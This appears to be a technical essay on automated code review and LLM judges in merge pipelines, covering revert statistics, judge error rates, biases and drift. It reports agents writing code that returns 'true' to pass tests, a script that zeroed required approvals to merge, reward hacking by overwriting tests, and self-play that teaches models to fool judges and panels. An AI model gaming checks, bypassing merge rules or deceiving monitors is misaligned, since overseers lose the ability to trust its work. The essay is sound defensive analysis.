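If each unreviewed change had the same probability p of being reverted later, the chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes would be (1 − p)^671. That chance is about 26% if p is 0.2%, so a clean record would not be surprising, but only about 2% if p is 0.6%. Vercel gives 0.6% as the upper end of its 95% range for the true rate, using the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion. Zero reverts in 671 changes is good evidence against a rate of several per cent, but is not enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.4%. If 58% of 400 pull requests a week merged unread, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 70 reverts a year.

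The difference between the two groups could easily be chance. There were two reverts in total, and if review had no effect on reverts, the probability that both would fall in the reviewed group is (513/1,184) × (512/1,183), or about 19%. Vercel is correct that skipping review made no measurable difference, but with so few reverts, only a big difference would have been measurable.

Vercel did not assign reviews at random. The 513 are the 43% of low-risk changes that someone reviewed voluntarily, and engineers probably ask for a second opinion more often when they are unsure of their work. If so, the reviewed changes were harder to begin with, and a similar revert rate in both groups could mean that review was helping. Some teams also like reviewing each other's code, which would bias the comparison less. About 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so the reviewed group may not have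 had much review.

Vercel could have settled this by requiring review for a random half of the LOW changes. It would have needed far more than 1,184 changes, because reliably telling a revert rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8% takes several thousand in each group. A repository of this size would take many months to produce that many.

The headline 58% doesn't quite fit the other figures either. Only LOW changes can skip review, and 43% of those were reviewed anyway, so at most 57% of all changes in that sample could have gone unreviewed, even if the classifier had marked every one LOW. The 58% must come from a different period or a different way of counting.

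### The security changes that get the wrong label

Vercel tuned its classifier to be cautious, and it marks 92% of security changes as HIGH. It marks the other 8% as LOW, and those can merge without human review unless something else stops them.

Phamous and colleagues don't say how many security changes the repository gets. If it had 20 a week, about 80 a year would get the wrong label.

CODEOWNERS is the main protection against security problems. If the login code is in a listed folder, a person has to review any change to it, however the classifier rates it. But security problems also turn up in ordinary folders. For example, a new page might display customer records without checking whether the visitor is allowed to see them. The classifier is also poorly suited to catching this, because it rates a change LOW unless it finds a line to quote as evidence of risk, and a missing check leaves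 no line to quote.

Beyond that, the repository relies on its automated tests, on authors asking for a review when they have doubts, and on weekly monitoring of reverts and rollbacks. Reverts and rollbacks are especially poor signals for security, because a page can leak data without loading any slower. Zero reverts in 671 changes is therefore very weak evidence that none of them introduced a vulnerability.

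Vercel has defences against text written to fool the classifier, and says that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk pull request approved automatically. This understates the problem, because an attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labelled LOW. The worst result is therefore the most harmful change anyone could make outside the protected paths.

A team needs to know what share of security changes get past both the classifier and the path rules. It can estimate this by running its old security changes through the classifier and checking how many of the missed ones touch protected paths. If the protected paths covered three quarters of the 8% that the classifier misses, about 2% of security changes would get past both. The protected paths will cover far fewer of the missed changes if the classifier tends to miss those in unexpected places.

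### Size, risk and two smaller systems

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewing agent made up of several smaller agents, including one that checks whether a change matches its description and another that looks for logic errors. The system approves over 19% of the company's pull requests without a human reviewer. It does not approve large ones, so engineers have to break them up.

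Refusing large changes keeps each one small enough for a reviewer to take in, but size is a poor guide to danger. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) writes that a twelve-line database change can lock a table with fifty million rows and take the service down, while three thousand lines of regenerated code may be harmless. North's company, Rewind, which backs up customers' data, limits changes to around ten thousand lines and grades risk separately, based on what its reviewing agents find.

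Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 pull requests, with no reverts. The company's revert rate for AI-written backend code is 0.53%. At that rate, 100 pull requests would produce about half a revert on average, so having none was the most likely result. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI wrote, reviewed and approved 497 pull requests, but Intercom gives no revert rate for this group.

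It does report that AI-written code is reverted about a tenth as often as human-written code (0.53% against 5.39% on the backend), and presents this as evidence for automated approval. But the figures group code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. Over 93% of Intercom's pull requests are agent-driven and only about 19% are approved automatically, so people must have approved most of the AI-written code in those figures. The few changes engineers still write by hand may also be the difficult ones.

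Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes the system used at Customer.io, which makes software for sending messages to customers. The system first measures how complex a change is, then raises that rating if the change touches something sensitive, and only then considers tests and rollback plans. The order matters because good tests make a complex change more trustworthy but no simpler. If tests could lower the complexity rating, an agent might get a major redesign approved by writing a lot of tests for it.

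The system approves over 60% of Customer.io's pull requests. Bates reports no production incidents after 500 such approvals, so the upper end of the 95% range for the incident rate is about 0.8%. There is no comparison group, and the system had sent the riskier changes to people.

### Using no human reviewers at all

StrongDM, whose team tells its agents that people must not review code, doesn't sort changes by risk in this way. It uses *scenarios* instead, which describe something a user wants to do from start to finish. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team wrote them after ordinary tests failed early on, because agents would write code that simply returned "true" to pass a narrow test. The team often kept the scenarios outside the codebase, as a holdout.

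Agents run the software through these scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results. The team measures what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of the outside services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Docs.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team when it had three people. He was surprised that they were building security software this way, since the product manages who has access to what. He reports that coding agents built the imitation services from public documentation, and that the team checked them for compatibility with widely used client libraries. These checks help, but the agents that wrote the product and the agents that wrote the imitation could both misread the same page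 of the documentation. The product would then pass every scenario and fail with the real service.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica, so it's hard to trace a failure to anyone responsible. McCarthy's account shows that a small team can build working software without reading the code, but he publishes no rate of defects, incidents or reverts.

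### Choices to make before turning on auto-merge

A team that does want to sort its updates has to start by listing what may never merge without a person. Rewind's list includes authentication, permissions, secrets, encryption and anything that changes who can approve future changes. Payments and changes that are hard to undo, such as deleting stored data, are obvious additions. North's team had a model scan each of its repositories and propose a list, which people then corrected, because the dangerous parts of a billing service differ from those of a code library.

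Deployment settings and the files that control automated tests belong on the list too, because an update that alters them can weaken the checks it has to pass. Human review seems to be least common for these updates. According to *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), agent authorship cut the odds of human review by 63.7%, even among outside contributors with no administrative privileges. The list should also include the judge's prompt, the holdout cases and the instructions that agents follow, since changing these can weaken the checks too. A pipeline that maintains reference text has no payments folder, so its owners would have to list subjects instead, such as medical doses or claims about living people.

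Some exclusions depend on who wrote the change. Rewind lets its bot approve a change that an agent wrote, but a person must press the merge button and becomes responsible for the result. Meta, by contrast, gives its most lenient risk thresholds to bots. Both policies are reasonable given their aims. Meta relies on the track record of narrow, repetitive jobs, while Rewind wants a person to answer for each change, however good the agent's track record is.

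The team also has to decide what happens when the pipeline can't determine whether a change is safe. At Vercel, a pull request goes to a person if the model fails or returns nonsense, but it gets the LOW label if the model works properly and finds no evidence of risk. RADAR requires every change in a diff to match a known safe type, so an unfamiliar change goes to a person. RADAR's default is safer for changes its designers didn't anticipate, but it sends more work to reviewers. In the latest figures, only about 26% of diffs passed the verification stage. If a cautious default sends reviewers too many harmless changes, they may start approving changes without reading them, including dangerous ones.

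The cautious default is still better for a new pipeline because its mistakes are visible. Engineers complain about needless reviews but not about risky changes that merge quickly. Once the team has seen enough examples of needless reviews, it can add a safe category for those changes.

Finally, someone has to control the thresholds. Loosening one helps the people waiting for reviews immediately, while the harm may take months to appear, so there will be steady pressure to loosen them. Rewind decided in advance that its bot could not approve anything for real until people agreed with at least 90% of its approvals. North reports about 99% agreement, but that figure comes from two weeks of data and covers only the approved changes that people also reviewed. Reviewers who could already see the bot's approval may have been inclined to go along with it.

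Rewind keeps its rules in a protected file, and a short program, not a model, applies them to the reviewing agents' findings. A person must review any change to the file, and the bot can't edit it. If engineers tell the bot to stop raising a type of problem, that instruction expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

Protecting a file doesn't help if an agent can turn off the protection. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial startup where agents worked through the technical lead's account, which could also change the merge rules. In one case, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Only people should be able to change the merge rules, using accounts that no agent can access.

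## Setting up the judge and measuring its errors

Once a team has decided which updates may skip human review, it needs to know how many bad ones the judge would let through. Published results are a poor guide, because a judge that does well on one kind of material can do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on public benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked third at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers, but thirteenth on questions with objectively correct answers.

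The team therefore has to test the judge on the team's own updates. It writes criteria, collects updates that people have labelled as good or defective, runs the judge on them, counts the errors and chooses a pass mark.

### Writing the criteria

Criteria are the questions a judge has to answer about each update. When writing them, it is safer to start from the team's record of what has gone wrong than from a list of the qualities of a good update, because such a list can leave out whole kinds of defect.

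Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an AI agent at their own company that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A judge scored test conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Reviewers who read the full transcripts found 30 recurring problems, and 15 of them fell outside these criteria. For example, the agent lost track of the cart's contents or mishandled the step where the customer confirms the order.

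The judge often detected these problems but had no suitable category for them. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes describing a fault in the cart or the confirmation step, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The notes had no effect because nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which blocked a conversation only if the agent crashed, failed to reply or broke a fixed rule. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate blocked none, while reviewers found 23 defects.

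These figures come from one product, and the judge was scoring conversations, so they don't predict how often a judge would miss defective updates. But any team can check for the same two faults. It can check which criterion each of its known defects would fail. It can also submit an update with a known defect to the real pipeline and confirm that it does not merge.

### Collecting labelled updates

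The next step is to gather updates that people have labelled as good or defective, with the type of each defect. Past updates are the obvious source. The original reviewers' verdicts are not reliable enough to serve as labels because reviewers miss bugs, so the set should include updates that someone later had to revert or repair.

If 10% of updates are defective, a random sample of 200 would include only about 20 defective ones, too few to measure the false-accept rate reliably. The team can add more defective updates without distorting the judge's error rates, because it calculates the false-accept rate from defective updates alone and the false-reject rate from good ones alone. The added defects must resemble the ones the pipeline will produce.

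Labels contain mistakes too. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check that tried to refute each one confirmed only 85. Wahi found a bug in the program that loaded human reviewers' decisions about contracts. If a certain piece of text was missing, the program recorded the contract as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. Cases where the judge and the label disagree are worth rereading, because sometimes the label is wrong.

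Before adjusting the judge, the team should divide the labelled updates into a tuning set and a reporting set. It uses the tuning set to revise the criteria, the prompt and the pass mark, and the reporting set to measure error rates once those are final. If the team rewrites the prompt to correct individual failures in the reporting set, that set has become part of the tuning set, and the team needs new labelled updates for an unbiased measurement.

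Small test sets give imprecise estimates of a judge's error rates. If a judge accepts 30 of 100 defective updates, the 95% confidence interval for its true false-accept rate runs from about 22% to 40%. A judge that catches all ten security defects in a test set could still miss more than a quarter of such defects in general.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a pipeline proposes 1,000 updates, 10% of them defective, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 30% of the defective ones.

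| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good updates | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Defective updates | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

The pipeline merges 885 updates, of which 30 (3.4%) are defective. Without the judge, 10% of merged updates would be defective, so the judge is useful, but it also rejects 45 good updates.

The judge agrees with the correct label on 925 of the 1,000 updates. An agreement rate of 92.5% sounds impressive, but a judge that accepted everything would score 90%. *Cohen's kappa* is a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

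κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two assessors who accepted 88.5% and 90% of updates at random would agree about 80.8% of the time, so this judge's kappa is (0.925 − 0.808) / (1 − 0.808), or about 0.61. In the chatbot comparisons that Norman and colleagues used, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Kappa is a better summary than raw agreement, but it combines the two kinds of error, and a team that wants to know what will merge needs a separate rate for each.

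A judge can agree with experts on most items even if it rejects almost nothing. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models assess feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

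These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter. The task also matters, since the judge that graded Java merge conflicts was too strict. A team can't tell whether its own judge is too lenient or too strict without counting its errors.

Adding more judges has limited benefit. In Jain and colleagues' data, a majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four of them veto an item raised this to 30.9%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that votes add little because judges tend to make the same errors. The correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of MiniMax models.

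The team should also count errors by type of defect. The overall false-accept rate of 30% in the example might be made up like this:

| Type of defect | Labelled cases | Accepted | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the changed lines | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Contradiction with existing text | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Missing requirement | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Damage to another part of the system | 10 | 8 | 80% |

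If the pipeline later produces fewer visible bugs and more of the last two types, the overall rate will rise even though the judge has not changed. With 20 defects of each of the first two types and 30 of each of the others, the judge would accept 48 of 100. Optimising against the judge can cause this kind of shift, and so can an ordinary change in the work. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call the resulting loss of agreement with human assessors *judge drift*. Because of it, a judge needs recalibrating from time to time.

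### Choosing the pass mark

If the judge returns a score, the team can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the pass mark. Suppose the rates in the example come from a pass mark of 7 out of 10, and that with a pass mark of 9 the judge accepts 80% of good updates and 10% of defective ones.

| Pass mark | Defective updates merged | Good updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 9 | 10 | 180 |

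The higher mark keeps out 20 more defective updates but rejects 135 more good ones. It is worth using if a merged defect does more than 135/20, or 6.75, times as much harm as a wrongly rejected update. If rejected updates go to a person, each wrong rejection adds a few minutes of reading, and the higher mark will often be the better choice. If the pipeline discards rejected updates, the team loses the good ones.

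A single pass mark doesn't account for how much harm each defect does. A leaked password is far more harmful than a clumsy sentence, but if scores are averaged across several criteria, good style could make up for the leak. For the most serious defects, the team can write separate criteria that block the merge whatever the total score.

Instead of trying different marks, the team could in principle ask the judge how likely the update is to be defective. If merging a defect is 20 times as bad as rejecting a good update, the team would reject any update with more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being defective. But a judge's stated confidence may be badly wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. On a set of real user questions,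 one model's average confidence was 90%, but it was right only 67% of the time. A team can use such numbers to rank updates from safest to riskiest, but it has to check them against labelled cases before treating them as probabilities.

### Position, length and tone

Some of a judge's errors come from features unrelated to quality. Research in 2023 described judges that favoured an answer because of its position, length or authorship. Newer models have improved on some of these biases more than others.

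Position bias affects judges that compare two versions, such as an old prompt and its proposed replacement. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first-placed answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have exposed Qwen 3 8B's bias, because it nearly always gave the same answer, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability.

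Lukassen and colleagues counted how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, beyond the changes they saw when they repeated the question in the same order. The swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models. The eight typed decision models cost about a thirty-seventh as much to run as the 2026 language models, but all eight had a clear position bias.

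The apparent effect of answer order depends on how it is measured. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, yet Norman and colleagues found a gap of only 0.02 for the same model. They used different test questions, but both results could hold even on the same questions, because changes towards the first answer and changes towards the second cancel out in an average. A pipeline can reduce the risk from order effects by running the comparison in both orders and accepting the new version only if it wins both times.

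A judge that scores one update at a time can't favour whichever update it sees first, but the way the rubric is presented can still affect its scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which scores shifted with the order of the criteria and with the labels used for the scores.

The most reassuring result on length again comes from Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. However, they used only one set of instructions, and tests that deliberately add filler have found length biases. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 models became biased against it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet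 4 preferred concise ones. A team can test its own judge by adding filler to good updates and checking whether the verdicts change. The team may want a judge that penalizes length in code comments, but the same judge could reject a page of documentation for including a necessary warning.

Tone is no less of a problem than before. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, one clearer and more coherent than the other. When the researchers added padding or rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at choosing the better answer fell from 94% to 77% on average, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 84%. Some of the drop may reflect sound judgement, since the rewriting could have made the answers less clear.

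### Preference for the model's own work

Many pipelines use the same model to write and judge updates, so a preference for its own work would raise the false-accept rate. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. But which models showed the most self-preference depended on the measure. One judge, Terra, showed the least when measured by scores, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones.

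*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. A model that couldn't solve a problem is likely to have trouble recognising anyone's bad solution to it. Self-preference is therefore only the difference between how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer and how often it prefers an equally bad one from a different model of similar ability.

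To check whether the judge favours the model that writes the pipeline's updates, the team collects defective updates from that model and similar ones from an unrelated model, then compares the judge's false-accept rates on the two sets. If the judge accepts the writing model's defective updates more often, the team should replace the judge, preferably with a model from another developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises several studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family as well as themselves.

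### Leniency towards tidy work

The most vivid examples of a judge overrating neat but faulty work come from Wahi's field report. It covers several months of prompt-rewriting loops on ten sets of test cases, nine about contracts and compliance and one about code quality. Most sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result comes from a single run, all the models belonged to one family, and outsiders can't rerun the systems. The report is good evidence that a judge can make a particular mistake, but not good evidence of how often judges make it.

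In one case, a service kept reserving memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. In another case, a code library contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge again gave 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge had found the relevant code and identified roughly what it did, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

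A judge can also penalize a system for the wrong thing. One contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The system under test correctly flagged the term as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon.

Most judges of new updates are *reference-free*, meaning they have no known correct answer to compare the update with. Supplying such an answer helps only if the judge can recognise the same point in different words. Another of Wahi's judges had an expert's explanation of why a clause was invalid. It failed a system that gave a different but valid explanation because an expected phrase was missing.

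### Six attempts to fix a judge

Wahi also tried to bring the code-quality judge's scores closer to the reference scores for 54 folders of code. Both used a five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact agreement | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original criteria | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A limit on the score for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
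| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A limit on the score for subscriptions left open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewriting the criteria in rounds 2 to 5 did not help. In round 6, Wahi kept the criteria unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Language models write one word after another, so a judge that gives its score first then has to produce reasons that fit it.

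These percentages come from only 54 folders. Agreement rose from 23 folders to 28 in the last round, and the original criteria had already reached 25. Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Judges that already reason at length before answering may gain less from the change. The change takes almost no effort, so a team should try it before spending weeks on the wording of its criteria. Even with the change, the judge disagreed with the reference on nearly half of the folders.

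Senior engineers provided the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 folders. A model that Wahi had tuned to match those engineers scored the other 39, so for most of the set the table shows how closely one model's scores matched another's.

The same 15 folders show why a team should not report results from its tuning set. Wahi adjusted the judge on them until it reached 80% agreement, but the same prompt then scored 51.9% on all 54. That means the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 tuning folders but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Either the prompt was fitted too closely to the 15, or the model's labels for the rest were worse than the engineers'. Human labels on a separate reporting set would have shown which explanation was right.

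### Recovering the true share of good updates

A pipeline's owners can see how many updates the judge accepts, but not how many are good. If they know the judge's error rates, they can work out how many are good from how many it accepts.

In the example, the judge accepts 95% of good updates and 30% of defective ones. If θ is the share of updates that are good, the share it accepts is 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ). The judge accepted 88.5%, and solving for θ gives

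θ = (0.885 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.90

In general, the formula is

share that are good = (share accepted − false-accept rate) / (share of good updates accepted − false-accept rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents it in the same form for language-model judges. The correction requires a judge that accepts good updates more often than defective ones.

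The uncorrected figure of 88.5% happens to be close to the true one because the 45 false rejects nearly cancel out the 30 false accepts. If half of the updates were defective, the judge would accept 62.5% of them, and the correction would reduce this to the true 50%. Defective updates would make up 24% of those merged.

In practice the error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating the resulting uncertainty. If the rates in the example came from 100 updates labelled good and 100 labelled defective, the 95% confidence interval for the share of defective updates would run from about 1.5% to 16%.

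The team can narrow this range by choosing which updates to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten defective updates first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In the example, the best division is three or four good updates for each defective one. But a team that mainly wants to know which defects get through still needs plenty of defective cases.

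Having people check a random sample of the updates would often be simpler. If they read 200 and found 180 good, the range for the share of good updates would be about 0.85 to 0.93, which is narrower than the range from the judge and the correction with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on a set of chatbot comparisons beat direct human labelling on this measure, though a judge did on an easier set. With the correction, however, the team can reuse the same labels for later batches as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

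It is a big assumption that a judge's error rates on labelled examples will hold for other data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study then used these error rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by human reviewers, which were absent from the labelled set. The paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the error rates carried over.

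In the same example, suppose the rates do not carry over because the mix of defects changes as described earlier, and the judge now accepts 48% of defective updates. It accepts 903 of the 1,000 updates instead of 885. The share of good updates is still 90%, but the team, which still assumes a false-accept rate of 30%, calculates (0.903 − 0.30) / 0.65, or about 0.93, and concludes that the share has risen to 93%. Meanwhile, the number of defective updates that merge has risen from 30 to 48.

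The correction is also unreliable if the judge can barely tell good updates from bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula's divisor is then close to zero, so small errors in the other numbers have large effects. If a judge accepts 96% of good updates and 75% of defective ones, the divisor is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21, and an error of one percentage point in the share accepted moves the estimate by almost five points. For a gate like the one Zhang and colleagues studied, which accepted everything in the batch, the divisor is zero and the formula gives no answer.

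### What a judge can and cannot see

Some defects can't be seen in the text the judge reads, so better criteria will not help it find them. Wahi's judge approved six prompt edits that turned out to make the system worse when the pipeline ran its test cases. One of them cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Giving the judge more material, such as the original request or the code that calls a changed function, can reveal some of these defects. Others appear only when someone runs the update or checks it against the outside world.

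| Aspect of the update | What the judge can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime behaviour | suspicious patterns, such as a file that the code opens and never closes | whether the code fails under real load, or how a model will respond to a new instruction |
| Missing requirements | gaps between the update and a written request that the judge has been given | needs that nobody wrote down |
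| Effects elsewhere | conflicts with other files included in its input | damage to parts of the system outside its input |
| False facts | contradictions within the text or with sources supplied to it | whether a plausible claim is true, or whether a supplied source is itself wrong |
| Combined effects | problems within the single update it is reading | harm from a series of updates that each look acceptable |

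## How the loop drifts towards what the judge rewards

A judge's measured error rates apply only to updates like those the team labelled. A closed loop builds on updates the judge scored highly, including those it scored highly by mistake, so the false-accept rate can rise even if nobody changes the judge or the kind of work it reviews.

### Why the errors don't average out

A language model judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, such as giving high marks to tidy code that leaks memory. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many updates, but repeated ones can lead the loop to produce more and more of whatever triggers them.

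Suppose 5% of a pipeline's defective updates include a false claim that the author tested the change. The judge accepts 90% of these and 30% of the other defective updates, so it accepts 33% of defective updates overall. Suppose each new round of defective updates has the same mix as those the judge accepted in the previous round. The false claim makes a defective update three times as likely to pass, so the share that include it rises from 5% to 14% after one round, 32% after two, 59% after three and 81% after four. By then the judge accepts 79% of defective updates. This can happen even if no model in the pipeline has detected the judge's weakness, because each round copies the updates that passed.

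The team would probably miss this weakness when it first tested the judge, because in a sample of 100 defective updates the claim would add only about three false accepts to the 30 the judge would make anyway.

Experimental evidence suggests that repeated mistakes do more damage than random ones. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, while a monitor penalised it for cheating. Some monitors were real, including a language-model judge. Others were simulations that were given the right answer but made random mistakes at a set rate. The simulated monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for the model to exploit. The researchers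 conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a machine-learning version called *overoptimisation* by optimising language models against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. As Wahi recounts, the predicted rating can keep rising while an independent measure of quality falls. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that something similar can happen without training, when a model repeatedly revises its own work in response to a score. Depending on the judge's errors, quality may rise and then fall, improve throughout or decline from the start.

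### A check that the judge never sees

Measuring drift requires a source of truth that the loop can't influence. For this, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems that each have one correct numerical answer.

In the main experiment, a model called Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question. The same model then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, Zhou trained it to prefer the accepted one. In this arrangement, called *self-play*, a model learns from judging its own work. A hidden check compared the final answers with the known solutions, but its results never reached the judge or the training process.

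Zhou also switched off the model's usual step-by-step reasoning. This kept its accuracy at about 20%, so there were many wrong answers that the judge might accept.

| On 1,319 test questions | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted (one run) | 65% | 91% |

The model had learned to write more convincing wrong answers, which made it look very good at mathematics to anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou gave the new answers to an unchanged copy of the original judge, it also accepted far more of the wrong ones, so the change was in the answers, not in the judge.

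A control experiment suggests that rewarding the judge's approval was the cause. Zhou repeated the training with the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

There is a limit to how large this gap can get. If a is the share of answers that are correct, the judge accepts a share equal to

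a × (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − a) × false-accept rate

Subtracting a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × false-accept rate − a × false-reject rate

The false-accept rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a. In the main experiment the starting accuracy was 20.9%, so the limit was 79.1 percentage points, and the gap reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap reached only 8.6 points. On a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the judge's acceptance rate was slightly below the true accuracy.

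If 90% of a pipeline's updates are good, the acceptance rate can't overstate that share by more than 10 points, but the judge could still accept nearly all of the defective 10%. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the judge in Zhou's experiment ended up accepting 54% of wrong answers.

### Why a panel of judges did not fix it

One response is to add judges from other developers, on the theory that an answer tailored to one judge won't fool the rest. Zhou tested this by having models that played no part in the training judge the answers.

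| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, which wrote the answers | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run that affected the panel least. Averaged over three runs, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 44% to 65%.

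If the three judges had made independent mistakes, they would all have accepted the same wrong answer about 47% of the time (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). They actually did so 55% of the time, barely less than the 57% for Llama alone, so the other two judges rejected few of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. Self-play also created new shared mistakes. Zhou counted 255 wrong answers that all three judges accepted only after self-play. For 117 of those questions, none of the judges had accepted the answer before self-play.

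Zhou argues that every judge without access to the correct answer partly scores how plausible an answer looks. If all the judges respond to plausibility, making wrong answers more plausible raises the acceptance rate under any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. Such rules include majority votes, averages and vetoes. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that one shared signal drives all the judges, but the results fit it fairly well.

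Making the panel's approval the training target was even worse. The share of wrong answers that fooled all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. A panel may still be useful where its members make different mistakes, but this needs checking, given the earlier finding that votes add little on ordinary cases. Wahi suggests testing whether outputs that fool one judge also fool the others, since high agreement may just mean the judges share a weakness.

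### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a remedy that worked. In its simplest version, the judge still sees the answer it is judging, but it must write its own answer to the question before comparing the two. It accepts only if they match.

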